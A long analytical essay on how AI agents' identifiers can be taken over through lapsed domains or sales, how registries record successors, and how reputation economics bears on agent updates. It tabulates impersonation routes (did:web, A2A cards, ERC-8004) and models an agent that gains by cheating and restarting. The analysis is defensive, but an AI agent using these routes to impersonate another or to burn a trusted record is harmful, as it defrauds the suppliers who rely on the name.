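An owner can also hand over a name willingly. QuickLens was an extension for Google's Chrome browser that searched the screen for images, and Google had given it a "featured" badge. According to The Hacker News (2026), its developer listed it for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it. On 1 February 2026, its page in Chrome's extension store showed a new owner. On 17 February, its roughly 7,000 users received an update that kept its original function but also removed protections from the websites they visited and ran code fetched from an outside server.

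John Tuckner of the security company Secure Annex pointed out that the malicious code never appeared in the extension's own files. The extension fetched new instructions from the server every five minutes and ran whatever it received. The buyer of an agent could similarly have it fetch part of its prompt at run time, and a hash of the installed program wouldn't reveal that part.

CyberScoop reports that Tuckner had tried this himself, buying an extension called "Website Blocker" for $50, paying $5 to transfer it and changing it to redirect traffic. He considers it "absolutely impossible" for users to know when something like this happens, which is slightly too strong for QuickLens, since the store page named the new owner and, as SC Media reports, the update asked for new permissions. But people rarely revisit the store page of something they have already installed. A notice on 1 February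 would have given QuickLens users 16 days to remove it.

### What the new holder gets

Someone who buys an expired name gets the name and whatever depends on it, but not the old keys, which are still with the previous owner or lost. The seller of a live name can also hand over the keys or sign control over to new ones. Identifiers with a self-certifying part, meaning a part calculated from a key or from the first entry of a key log, therefore protect well against takeover of an expired name but hardly at all against a sale.

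| Identifier | How the new holder gets it | What he gains | What a self-certifying part would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| did:web | Buys the lapsed domain | The name, and the power to publish any key under it | His key would not match a hash in the name |
| A2A agent card | Buys the lapsed domain | The card's address, where he can publish a card signed with his own key | His card would fail the check if the supplier's record of the agent included the old key |
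| Agent Name Service | Registers the released provider name, if the directory allows it | The name, and a new certificate if the authority issues one | His key would not match a hash in the name |
| ERC-8004 registration file on a website | Buys the lapsed domain | The agent's description and service addresses, but not the token or wallet | The wallet address on the blockchain already exposes forged signatures |
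| ERC-8004 token | Buys it from the owner | The number, the feedback and the right to appoint a wallet | Nothing, because the owner authorised the transfer |
| KERI identifier | Pays the owner to rotate to his keys | The whole identifier and its history | Nothing, because the rotation is valid |

In the opening example, the supplier would have caught the stranger if it had saved the agent's old key and held any order whose new key had no link to the old one. Suppliers that look up the current document for each order and save nothing are the most exposed. A new supplier is also exposed because it has no old key to compare.

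With did:webvh, the stranger couldn't add his key to the old log, because buying the domain wouldn't give him the update keys. He would have to start a new log, and the hash in the identifier would then be different. This helps a supplier that stored the whole identifier, but not one that stored only wholesaler.example and accepts whatever identifier it finds there.

The stranger can rewrite the agent's ERC-8004 file without changing anything on the blockchain, so customers who look up the agent will send their requests to his server. He can't sign as the agent, but a customer sending him confidential documents may never ask him to sign anything.

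The Agent Name Service includes the version number in an agent's name. Someone who acquired the provider's name could present their own agent as version 2.3 of the purchasing agent, and an attentive supplier might take it for an ordinary upgrade.

The damage can be greater if the lapsed domain belonged to an issuer of credentials. Suppose the trade association that certifies agents uses a did:web identifier, then dissolves and lets its domain lapse. Whoever buys the domain can publish their own key as the association's and sign certificates for any agent. They can also publish a new list of withdrawn certificates that leaves out an agent that failed the association's tests. The association's genuine certificates would stop passing the check, because its old key would no longer be in the DID document.

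### Defences and what they cost

**Never reissuing a name** removes the first route. SoulAuth, Trantor Labs' identity system, has this rule, and Lee and Narayanan report that Google doesn't give old email addresses to new users. When they wrote, Yahoo and Microsoft did, so that people could choose short, memorable usernames. Phone companies can't easily stop reissuing numbers, because the supply of ten-digit numbers is finite and more than 860 million American numbers were in use at the end of 2018. Adding a digit would be extremely expensive because many automated devices can dial only ten.

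Agent registries have no such shortage. TessIndex gives each agent a random 96-bit number, and with about 8 × 10^28 available, it never needs to reuse one. It does have to keep an entry for every retired agent. Readable names are scarcer, and an operator only rents its domain. A registry can therefore allow a readable name to be reassigned while using the number as the agent's permanent identity.

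**Quarantine periods** temporarily keep a released name out of use. American phone companies must wait at least 45 days before reassigning a number and may wait up to 90, or 365 for a business line. Carrier staff seemed unsure of the rule, and Lee and Narayanan got seven different answers from 13 calls to T-Mobile. A quarantine helps only if the people who rely on the name learn during that time that it has stopped working. A supplier that gets weekly orders from an agent will notice within 45 days, but one that deals with the agent once a year may not. Even a long quarantine might achieve little under Hugging Face's redirects, because the old name keeps working and nobody has a reason to replace it.

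**Expiry checks** take little effort and work well against takeovers through lapsed domains. After a registration expires, its owner typically has up to 45 days to renew at the normal price and another 30 to get it back for a higher fee. Five days later the registrar releases the name. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes a daily check of the domains behind its users' email addresses. When a domain enters the 30-day period, PyPI marks the address as unverified and stops sending password resets to it, about 35 days before a stranger could register the domain. PyPI did this to more than 1,800 addresses between early June and mid-August 2025. An owner who renews during the 30-day period only has to verify the address again.

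Google introduced a similar check after Saraf and Balassiano reported their attack. It now scans daily for Hugging Face models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and stops customers from deploying them on Vertex AI.

A supplier could check its customers' domains the same way and hold orders from any whose domain is about to lapse. It should confirm each alarm by hand, because the bulk search by Zahan and colleagues was often wrong. The check doesn't detect domains that are transferred without expiring. PyPI says it ignores these transfers because it assumes both parties are cooperating in a legitimate transfer. That is a reasonable compromise for a package library, but a supplier that extends credit should treat a known change of owner as a change of debtor.

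**Verifying again after a transfer** is the main defence against takeover by sale. ERC-8004 does part of this: a sale clears the agent's wallet address but leaves the seller's feedback in place. A registry could also hide old ratings, or mark them as belonging to a previous owner, until the buyer proves its identity.

This slows honest sales. When the packaging group bought the wholesaler in March, a week-long freeze by the registry would have stopped the agent's orders at every supplier at once. I still expect most suppliers would accept a freeze when only the agent is sold, since they would run a credit check on an unknown buyer anyway. The harder problem is that a registry can react only to transfers recorded on the blockchain, and none is recorded if the seller gives the buyer the owner's key.

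A new domain owner can't inherit **credentials that name a key as well as a domain**. If the trade association certifies only "did:web:wholesaler.example:purchasing", whoever controls the website can present the certificate. If the certificate also contains a hash of the agent's key, a new owner without that key can't. The association then has to issue a new certificate whenever the agent changes its key, unless the certificate instead names the first entry of the agent's key log, which stays the same when the key changes.

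Saraf and Balassiano recommend the equivalent for models. A developer can add the identifier of one exact version to the download instruction, so that the program rejects a stranger's replacement. The program also stops receiving the original author's improvements, and the download fails if the author deletes the model. Saraf and Balassiano suggest that operators of sensitive systems scan the model and keep their own copy.

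Strict identifiers can also lock out honest users. Ayrey reports that services hesitate to rely on Google's "sub", and quotes an unnamed engineer at a large technology company who said that it changes in about 0.04% of logins. At that rate, a service with a million logins a week would wrongly turn away 400 people. This is one engineer's figure, and Google still advises developers to use the identifier as their main way to recognise users. If the figure is right, a service could ask only those 400 for a second proof, such as a code sent to their phones if they still have the same numbers.

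Binding a credential to a key does not stop a buyer who has also bought the key. It helps if someone else must keep renewing the credential. If the wholesaler, under its own company identifier, issues the agent's €20,000 ordering credential for one day at a time, a buyer who gets the agent but not the company will still have the familiar name and a valid key, but by the next morning will no longer have permission to order in the wholesaler's name.

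## How do registries record successors, mergers and retirements?

SoulAuth's rule is that nobody may ever reuse an agent's old name, but a supplier that looks up the name years later still needs to learn whether the agent has stopped and what replaced it. Whoever runs the registry must also decide whether an agent with a new model or operator keeps its entry or gets a new one. Registries of companies, journals and DNA sequences have had to settle both questions, and their rules differ.

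### Companies

Firms that trade in financial markets identify themselves with a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code. Forty organisations issue the codes under rules from GLEIF, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation. GLEIF's *State Transition and Validation Rules for Common Data File formats* (2025) allows each company only one LEI and forbids reusing a code. A company that moves to another issuer keeps its LEI.

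Whether an event ends the LEI depends on whether the legal entity survives it:

| Event | What happens to the LEI |
|---|---|
| New name, address or legal form | Stays in use |
| Insolvency, liquidation or dissolution in progress | Stays in use, with the event on the record |
| Insolvency, liquidation or dissolution completed | Retired |
| Merger, for the company that ceases to exist | Retired |

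The wholesaler would have kept its LEI when the packaging group bought it in March. After the wholesaler became insolvent in November, its record should have shown an insolvency in progress. A supplier that checked the record could have stopped shipping on credit.

GLEIF keeps the state of the company separate from the state of the record. The company is active or inactive. The record has one of several statuses, of which five matter most to an outsider:

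- ISSUED: the issuer has checked the data and the next yearly check isn't overdue.
- LAPSED: the company still operates but hasn't renewed.
- RETIRED: the company has ended.
- DUPLICATE: the company already had another LEI.
- ANNULLED: the issuer assigned the code by some other mistake.

Retired, duplicate and annulled records stay public, so that somebody reading an old contract can still find out whom a code referred to.

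GLEIF has dropped the status MERGED. A merged company now has the status RETIRED, and a separate event gives the reason. GLEIF's *LEI-CDF 3.1 and RR-CDF 2.1 and REPEX-CDF 2.1 Samples* (2021) shows how issuers should convert the old records. Issuers could label all of them mergers without investigating what had happened, so the reason on a converted record is weaker evidence than the reason on a new one.

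Each event has a type, a status, the date it took effect, the date the issuer recorded it, the fields it changed and the documents that support it. Issuers add events but don't rewrite them. In one of GLEIF's samples, a fictional company announces a merger and later calls it off. The issuer adds an event marked as in progress, with the expected date and successor. After the cancellation, it adds another event marked as withdrawn and leaves the first in place.

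The successor field gives the LEI of whoever continues the company, or the legal name if the successor has no LEI. A company that splits can have several successors, and GLEIF (2022) provides a sample in which each is tied to the event that created it. Software written for the older format may find only one successor, because GLEIF kept the old single-successor link for compatibility, and that link returns only the first LEI listed. A creditor whose debtor split in two could therefore be directed to the wrong company.

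*CREDIT SUISSE SERVICES AG*, a page on an LEI reseller's website, shows a real retired record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| LEI | 549300Q1YEIYSEUSRP63 |
| Legal name | CREDIT SUISSE SERVICES AG |
| Entity status | INACTIVE |
| Registration status | RETIRED |
| Company created | 2 June 2015 |
| Initial registration | 30 October 2020 |
| Next renewal date | 23 May 2026 |
| Last update | 10 June 2026 |
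| Issuer | Bloomberg Finance L.P. |
| Validation | FULLY_CORROBORATED |
| Direct and ultimate parent | NON_PUBLIC |

The reseller's copy lists no successor or event. A reader learns that the company has closed, but would have to look in GLEIF's own data to find out who took over its contracts.

### How many records are out of date?

GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) counted 1,195,418 lapsed LEIs in August 2026, about 38% of the 3,157,150 LEIs for active entities. It also reports an average data quality score of 99.99. The score can be this high despite the lapsed records because it measures whether records follow the rules, and a record correctly marked as lapsed follows them. For example, the check for a plausible renewal date in GLEIF's *Data Quality Checks Details* applies only to ISSUED records.

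Companies lose little by not renewing a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). According to a draft glossary on the Finnish government's Suomi.fi, a lapsed LEI is overdue for renewal but still valid. The legal publisher Mondaq reports that a firm submitting derivatives reports in the EU may use a lapsed LEI even for new trades. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) puts the overall renewal rate at 57.1%. LEI Worldwide, which sells LEI services and so has an interest in renewals, reports that only 15% of Indian LEIs have lapsed and credits this to the central bank, which ties LEIs to live banking obligations. In China, 97% have lapsed, probably because one large batch was never renewed. Two countries aren't much evidence, but it is plausible that firms renew when they would lose something by not renewing.

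Mergers and name changes may reach the record faster than renewals do. Manolova (2025), in *Transforming Data into Opportunities*, reports that 590,459 of 3,135,298 records had at least one event by the end of November 2025, and that events taking effect after 1 November appeared in the data within 1.6 days on average. That average probably understates the delay because it can include only events that issuers had recorded by the time of the count, so a merger reported three months late would be left out. GLEIF also takes data from outside sources, daily or weekly, and asks issuers to check any record that seems out of date.

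The current list of 20 event types has turned out to be too detailed. The system's Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC) found that companies seldom reported some of them, and in 2026 it proposed combining liquidation, bankruptcy, insolvency and voluntary arrangement into one type, and break-ups, demergers and spin-offs into another. A list of reasons for agent updates should probably start with about five.

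### Research organisations

The Research Organization Registry (ROR) gives identifiers to universities, laboratories and other bodies that do research. It originally copied its data from another registry, GRID. Organisations that GRID removed therefore disappeared from ROR at the next copy, and 1,295 identifiers stopped leading anywhere (ROR, 2022). In December 2022, ROR restored them from old GRID data and introduced the statuses "inactive", for an organisation that has stopped operating, and "withdrawn", for a record that should not have existed.

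Two of its records show the difference:

| Field | Company that split | Duplicate entry |
|---|---|---|
| ROR ID | 01a5v8x09 | 00zg0xv61 |
| Name | JDSU (United States) | Midwestern University |
| Status | inactive | withdrawn |
| Successor | Viavi Solutions (United States), 059a9e323 | Midwestern University, 046yatd98 |

JDSU split into two companies, but ROR lists only the one that carries on its work. That is enough for a librarian matching old papers to institutions, but not for a supplier with an unpaid invoice, who needs to know which company took on the debt. ROR also uses the status "inactive" for splits, mergers and closures, so the reader has to find the reason elsewhere.

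Viavi's record points back to JDSU, but successor links don't always have a matching predecessor link, according to ROR's release notes (2022). ROR searches also return only active organisations by default, so someone who searches for an old name may wrongly conclude that the organisation was never registered. An agent registry should show retired agents by default, with a warning, because a supplier most needs to find an agent's entry when an order arrives from an agent that has been retired.

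### Papers, journals, sequences and devices

A digital object identifier (DOI) names a paper or dataset and leads to a web page about it. The agencies that register DOIs don't delete them. If a publisher withdraws a dataset, its DOI should lead to a tombstone page that still gives the title, authors and date, with a notice that the data are gone. The publisher has to keep that page online, or the DOI will lead to a dead link.

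An International Standard Serial Number (ISSN) identifies a journal or magazine and is tied to its title. A major change of title requires a new number, even if the editors and readers stay the same, and the records link the old number to the new one. For most languages written in an alphabet, a change to the first five words is normally major, but a different spelling is not. This rule would work poorly for agents, because renaming the purchasing agent would give it a new identifier but replacing its model would not.

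GenBank, the American public archive of DNA and RNA sequences, gives each sequence a permanent accession number and adds a version number. If the submitter corrects even one letter, the version goes up by one and the accession stays the same. Changes to the notes around the sequence don't affect the version. The first published genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has this record:

| Field | Value |
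|---|---|
| Accession | MN908947 |
| Version | MN908947.3 |
| Description | Severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 isolate Wuhan-Hu-1, complete genome |
| Length | 29,903 bases |
| Comment | Replaced MN908947.2 on 17 January 2020 |

A scientist can use MN908947 to retrieve the current genome, or MN908947.2 to retrieve the earlier version and repeat an old analysis.

Medical software is the closest case to an AI agent, because the product keeps its name while its behaviour changes. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires a new device identifier when a change affects the software's performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data. Such changes can include new or modified algorithms. Bug fixes, security patches and other minor revisions require only a new production identifier, which works like a version number.

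These registries would treat the overnight model swap in three different ways. LEI, ROR and ISSN rules would require no change, because the operator and the name are the same. GenBank's rule, which suits the supplier best, would keep the identifier and raise the version, as the wholesaler's signed version list does. The device rule would probably require a new identifier, since a new model is a new algorithm. Its distinction between major and minor changes is still useful for deciding who needs to be told. Every supplier should be notified of a new model, while a corrected typing error needs only a line in the log. The difficulty is that the manufacturer judges which changes are minor, as the wholesaler would here.

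### What agent registries and model catalogues show

Agent registries record very little about successors, mergers or retirements. An ERC-8004 registration file has an "active" field that the owner sets to true or false. A signed A2A card has a version number but no field for retirement. Software that looks up a DID can report that the owner has deactivated it. None of the three has a standard field for a successor, so the wholesaler would have to name the replacement agent in a free-text description. The official registry of MCP servers, which lists tools for agents, marks each version as active, deprecated or deleted.

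Model providers withdraw versions often and keep better records. Anthropic publishes a list that marks each model as active, legacy, deprecated or retired and recommends replacements. On Hugging Face, an author can choose to name a newer model in the old model's description file, and the site then shows visitors a link to it.

Providers commonly offer a dated name for one fixed version of a model and a general name that points to the current version. After a provider retires a version, requests under its dated name return an error, and the wholesaler's purchasing agent stops until somebody chooses another model. Requests under the general name still work, but a different model answers them.

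### A minimal record for an agent

Seven fields cover the cases that these registries had to deal with:

| Field | Content | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent name that nobody reuses | Old contracts must stay readable |
| Version | A number that rises with each change | GenBank's readers can cite an exact text |
| Reason | New model, new configuration, new operator, retirement or correction | "Inactive" in ROR doesn't distinguish a merger from a closure |
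| Predecessor | The previous version, and any agent that this one replaces | The supplier can find the earlier orders |
| Successor | The agent or agents that take over | A retired LEI without one leaves creditors guessing |
| Date | When the change took effect and when the signer recorded it | Late entries become visible |
| Signer | Whoever vouches for the entry | The supplier can judge how far to believe it |

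The model swap needs one entry. A merger needs more, because a company can disappear legally long before anyone switches off its computers. When Credit Suisse AG merged into UBS AG, it ceased to exist, but UBS told clients that the two banks had not yet merged their operations and still ran two sets of systems. Suppose that the packaging group had merged with the wholesaler on 1 February instead of buying it, that the wholesaler had ceased to exist, and that its agent had kept ordering until June. The hashes that link each entry to the one before are left out:

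| Field | Model swap | Merger of the operators | Old agent retired | Group's agent takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | did:example:purchasing-agent | did:example:purchasing-agent | did:example:purchasing-agent | did:example:group-buyer |
| Version | 3 | 4 | 5 (final) | 8 |
| Reason | New model: A to B | New operator: wholesaler merged into group | Retirement | New configuration: takes over the old agent's orders |
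| Predecessor | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 7, and did:example:purchasing-agent |
| Successor | None | None | did:example:group-buyer | None |
| Took effect | 14 October | 1 February | 1 June | 1 June |
| Recorded | 14 October | 20 January | 1 June | 1 June |
| Signer | Wholesaler | Wholesaler and group | Group | Group |

The wholesaler signs the merger entry in January because the wholesaler won't exist after 1 February. If the deal collapsed, it would add an entry withdrawing the merger, as in GLEIF's sample. Nobody goes back to add a successor to version 3, because editing version 3 would break the hash chain. The supplier finds version 4 through version 4's link back to version 3.

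A link between two agents should count only if both records contain it. Without that condition, any new agent could name the purchasing agent as its predecessor and claim its 200 paid orders, and a thief with the old agent's keys could name his own agent as its successor. ROR can accept one-sided links because its staff review the changes, whereas agent operators write their own entries.

Financial reporting rules also suggest how to handle business that is still open. In EU derivatives reports, a retired LEI can be used to end a trade or report an error, but not to report a new trade. The supplier could likewise accept cancellations and corrections from the retired agent but refuse new orders. Under guidelines published by Better Regulation on reporting loans of securities, the data repository replaces the old LEI with the new one in all outstanding transactions after a merger. According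 to the guidelines, a partial acquisition or spin-off may affect only some of these transactions, so a group that bought only half of the wholesaler's business would have to list the orders it was taking over.

Closed orders should keep the old identifier. ROR suggests that users may wish to replace inactive identifiers with their successors', which is sensible for counting a university's papers. Replacing the identifier in the supplier's accounts would make order 201 look as if the group's agent had signed it.

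Unlike an LEI, the record has no renewal date. More than a third of active LEIs have lapsed, so a yearly renewal for agents would probably produce many overdue entries that everyone ignored. The agent's ordering credential already expires, which gives the operator a good reason to renew it.

The supplier can check a merger in the company register and, if the firms have LEIs, in GLEIF's data, where the LEI issuer has compared the entry with official documents. For the change from Model A to Model B, the supplier has only the wholesaler's signature as evidence.

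## What does an unbroken key say about behaviour after an update?

Suppose Model B did take over the purchasing agent on 14 October, as the wholesaler recorded. The next morning, order 201 arrives with a valid signature from the same key as before. The signature proves only that someone who controlled the key signed the order. It would be just as valid if Model B had ordered twice as many boxes as the wholesaler needed, or if the wholesaler had sold the agent and its keys on the 13th.

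The supplier can still infer that the wholesaler has a reason not to cheat, because it would lose the record attached to this name if it did. The record may also help to predict what the agent will do, if the update did not change its behaviour too much. Economists have studied the incentive not to cheat for decades, and their results show when it fails.

### Cheap names

How carefully people protect a name depends on how easily they can replace it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed internet forums and marketplaces, where people could get a new name with a few keystrokes. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everybody can look up what each name has done. A fraction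 α of the players leaves each period, and newcomers replace them.

If nobody can change names, the players can cooperate all the time, apart from accidents, by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous period. If names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and pass for a newcomer, which economists call whitewashing. Cooperation can survive this if newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who sometimes cheats him in return, and this loss makes a fresh name costly enough that players keep their old ones. The average payoff per period is then

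1 − α/(2 − α),

or about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each period, compared with 1 when names are permanent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers bear the cost because nobody can tell them from cheats.

Generating a new key for an agent is also free, so the supplier has good reason to ask unfamiliar agents to pay in advance. The wholesaler's purchasing agent is past that stage, but would have to go through it again under a new name. Its long use of one name also counts slightly in its favour. *Reputation-driven industry dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) models a market in which firms that have done badly leave and some return under new names, so new entrants have the lowest reputation of any active firms. *Entrants' Reputation and Industry Dynamics* cites estimates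 that about 8% of residential plumbing firms in Illinois change names within a year, compared with only 0.5% of listed American companies, though some of those firms had innocent reasons.

Friedman and Resnick point out that an entry fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating may keep poor players out altogether. They prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, where an intermediary certifies one name per person for each forum or market. The intermediary uses a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it sign the name without seeing it. GLEIF's rule of one LEI per company serves a similar purpose without the secrecy.

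Such an identifier would stop the wholesaler from abandoning its record. But in Friedman and Resnick's model, the same player decides how to act for as long as the name lasts, whereas the wholesaler's agent may have started deciding differently overnight.

### Names for sale

Models of trade in names drop that assumption. In Tadelis (1999), *What's in a Name?*, a firm's only asset is its name, and customers can't see when a name changes hands. Names are then always traded, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, explain that this is because a good new owner can build a reputation himself, whereas a bad one can't and therefore wants to buy one. In a later model, Tadelis (2001), *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

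In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, Mailath and Samuelson (2001) conclude that competent buyers are most likely to buy an average name and improve it, while inept buyers either buy an excellent name and run it down or buy a poor one. A record of 200 clean orders out of 200 is an excellent name, so it may well attract the kind of buyer the supplier should worry about, as happened when the browser extension QuickLens was sold.

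A name can be a better guide to quality if customers can see that it has been sold. Hakenes and Peitz use the example of German doctors who buy a retiring colleague's practice. Privately insured patients bring in higher fees, and patients learn from one period of treatment whether the new doctor is good. A bad doctor soon loses the valuable patients, so he won't pay as much for the practice as a good doctor will. Good doctors therefore buy the good practices, and patients do well to stay. Many leave before finding out, though. According to a guidebook that Hakenes and Peitz cite, an average of 30% of privately insured patients leave after a change of owner. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) also finds that customers can go on trusting a name after seeing it sold, and that competent firms can set themselves apart by buying such names.

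Public records of sales might therefore attract better buyers for agents, as well as warn the supplier. But the doctors' case depends on customers finding out quickly. With four orders a week and thirty days' credit, a dishonest buyer of the purchasing agent would receive about 17 deliveries before the first payment fell due. A supplier that learns of a sale should shorten the payment period until the new owner has paid a few bills.

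Trade in names can also encourage good behaviour. An owner who is about to retire has little reason to keep behaving well unless they can sell the name. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which the chance to sell keeps owners honest until they leave.

If a wholesaler changes its AI agent's model without telling a supplier, the supplier should expect less harm than if the wholesaler had secretly sold its name. In both cases, something else now makes the decisions under the old name. But a buyer may want the name in order to exploit it, whereas a wholesaler that changes its model still owes the supplier money and still needs boxes next month. The supplier can't tell from an unchanged key which has happened.

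### Burning a good record

The wholesaler may also decide to cheat without selling anything. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, work out when an agent gains by destroying its own reputation. Their agent has an average score and a "maturity", which measures how much evidence supports the score, and both attract business. In each period it either works honestly for a fee or takes what it can and restarts from a poor position. Cheating pays when what they call the temptation function is positive, meaning that cheating now and carrying on from the restart is worth more than staying honest. If reputations change very slowly, the condition is

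(θ − s)v − r + w > (f − as)v / (1 − β).

- v is the value of the business entrusted to the agent in each period.
- θ is the share of v that a cheat can keep, and f is the share an honest agent earns.
- s is the stake, a deposit that a cheat forfeits, as a share of v.
- a is the cost of tying up each euro of the deposit for one period.
- r is the reset cost of getting back into business.
- w is what the agent can expect to earn after restarting.
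- β is the value today of a euro earned next period.

Suppose the wholesaler buys €20,000 of boxes a month on credit. If it stopped paying, it could resell them and keep 70% of their value. Honest trading earns it 6%, or €1,200 a month. With β at 0.9, a steady monthly income is worth ten months' income today, so honesty is worth €12,000. Restarting under another name would cost €1,000 and bring in so little business at first that w is only about €100. These numbers are based on values assumed in Gatta and colleagues' simulations, converted into euros, and are not estimates from a real market.

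| Situation | Value of cheating | Value of honesty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 a month | €13,100 | €12,000 | Cheat |
| €5,000 a month | €2,600 | €3,000 | Stay honest |
| €20,000 a month, restart costs €2,500 | €11,600 | €12,000 | Stay honest |
| €20,000 a month, with a 10% deposit that costs 3% a month to tie up | €11,100 | €11,400 | Stay honest |

The top two rows show that a better record can make cheating more attractive. A trusted customer has more future business to lose, but it also has more unpaid goods in its warehouse. Without a deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − β). Here θ is 0.7 and f/(1 − β) is 0.6. If the wholesaler valued next month's euro at 95 cents, honesty would be worth €24,000 and it would never cheat. The supplier can't see how patient the wholesaler is, so it should be wary of raising the credit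 limit after every fifty successful orders.

The reset cost depends mostly on whether the key is tied to someone who can be held to account. Gatta and colleagues distinguish a protocol identity, such as an ERC-8004 number, from an economic identity, which ties the agent to such a party. They note that ERC-8004 provides only the first. If the key belongs to a registered company, cheating also brings lawsuits and the expense of founding another company, which together probably cost far more than €1,000. An unbroken key keeps the wholesaler's own money at stake only if the wholesaler can't cheaply abandon the company along with the key.

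Keeping the same identity after misconduct can also weaken discipline. Gatta and colleagues show that cheating becomes more attractive if the agent can carry on under its old name, because it keeps more of its reputation than it would after a forced restart. They prove this only for a fixed view of the agent's future prospects, but their simulations generally agree. A supplier should judge failures by their size. If an agent steals €18,000 by not paying for one order after 200 good ones, its success rate is still 99.5%, and a supplier that looks only at the average would hardly react.

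A larger deposit isn't always better either. In the model, an agent that always stays honest puts less effort into its work when the deposit is larger, because the cost of the deposit makes extra business less profitable. This matters after an update, when the supplier is more likely to suffer from carelessness than from theft. A large deposit might protect the supplier from a dishonest wholesaler but give an honest one slightly less reason to test Model B.

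### What 200 clean orders are worth

Even a careful and honest wholesaler can install a model that behaves badly, so the supplier also needs to estimate how often orders will go wrong. Count an order as a failure if it is seriously wrong or the payment is late. Before order 1, the supplier didn't know the agent's failure rate. Statisticians often describe such uncertainty with a Beta distribution, and Beta(1, 19) has a mean of 5%, as if the supplier had already seen 20 orders and one had failed. After n orders without a failure, the mean is

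1 / (20 + n).

After 200 clean orders it has fallen to 1/220, or 0.45%.

Now the wholesaler replaces the model. Let e be the probability that the update replaces the agent's behaviour with a fresh draw from the distribution the supplier started with, as if a stranger had taken over. Otherwise the behaviour stays as it was. The expected failure rate for order 201 is

(1 − e) × 0.45% + e × 5%.

If e is 0.2, an invented figure, the result is 1.36%, three times the rate before the update. On an €18,000 order that the supplier would lose entirely, the expected loss rises from about €80 to about €245.

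Suppose the next 50 orders are also clean. The probability of this is 219/269, or 81%, if the agent kept its old behaviour and 19/69, or 28%, if the update replaced it. The clean run cuts the probability that the update replaced the behaviour from 20% to about 8%, and the expected failure rate returns to about 0.45%.

| Probability that the update replaces the behaviour | Failure rate just after the update | After 50 more clean orders | Clean orders needed to get back to 0.45% |
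|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45% | 0.37% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.68% | 0.39% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 1.36% | 0.45% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.73% | 0.64% | 85 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.43% | 200 |

In the bottom row, the old record doesn't help the supplier predict the next order, so the agent is effectively a new customer, even though its key is as unbroken as in the top row. The key lets the supplier attribute all 200 orders to this agent, and without it every row would start at 5%. But how well those orders predict the next one depends entirely on e.

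A longer record can lower the estimate only so far. With e at 0.2, the estimate just after an update can't fall below 0.2 × 5%, or 1%, even if the agent has 10,000 clean orders behind it. At four orders a week, 50 orders take about three months. If the wholesaler updated the model every three months, the estimate would rise back to about 1.36% each time.

An early failure also raises the estimate much more after an update. Had the wholesaler kept Model A, one failure at order 201 would have raised the estimate from 0.45% to 0.9%. After the swap, the same failure raises it from 1.36% to 7.2%, because the failure makes it 73% likely that Model B behaves quite differently from Model A.

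This can make the wholesaler more careful. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture *Reputation in Markets*, describes a version of Mailath and Samuelson's model in which a firm's type, competent or inept, is redrawn each period with probability λ. If λ is 1, customers learn nothing from the firm's history, so it has no reason to make an effort. If λ is 0, effort doesn't last either, at least in the simpler equilibria where the firm doesn't randomise, because customers stop reacting to a bad result after a long run of successes. For any value in between, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always works hard, provided the cost of effort is low enough. A supplier that treats updates with some suspicion therefore gives the wholesaler a reason to keep trying after order 200.

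The calculation treats an update as all or nothing, but a real one might make the agent better at handling invoices and tougher in negotiations. The supplier can allow for this by keeping a separate record for each kind of problem. For late payment, e is close to 0 if the accounts department pays the bills, but it could be much higher for wrong quantities or sudden cancellations, which the model controls.

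### If the wholesaler tests first

The wholesaler could object that 0.2 is too high, because it would run Model B on old orders before the switch and reject it if it made mistakes. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) offers some theoretical support for this. It models a firm whose quality depends on its past investments. In Wolitzky's account of the model, quality resets at random moments, and it is more likely to reset to high if the firm was investing at the time. When customers learn mainly from bad news, such as a missed payment, firms with good reputations have the most reason to invest. The wholesaler has 200 clean orders to protect, so by this argument it should test more carefully than a newcomer would.

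The objection holds for failures that hurt both sides. The wholesaler doesn't want its agent to order the same boxes twice, and even a simple test would probably catch that. But the wholesaler tests for its own interests, so it would count the test as a success if Model B bargained much harder with suppliers. Some updates reach the agent without any test, for example when a platform upgrades a rented model automatically. There is little public evidence on how operators test their agents before release, so a supplier shouldn't assume much about that testing.

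Passing a test can justify a much lower e, but only if a changed agent would probably have failed it. Suppose the wholesaler replays the supplier's 200 past orders through Model B and shares the result. If an unchanged agent passes 95% of the time and a changed one 30%, a pass lowers e from 0.2 to about 0.07, and the expected failure rate for the next order falls from 1.36% to 0.79%. If a changed agent would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers e only to 0.19. The supplier should therefore ask what changes the test has caught before. The supplier also needs some assurance that the model that passed is the one now placing orders.

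Earlier updates also provide evidence about e, and the supplier needs the signed version list to know how many there have been. If the supplier's initial uncertainty about e is Beta(1, 4), with a mean of 0.2, then 15 updates that left the agent's behaviour unchanged would lower the mean to 0.05. In practice it would take more updates, because a clean run after an update is only partial evidence that nothing changed.

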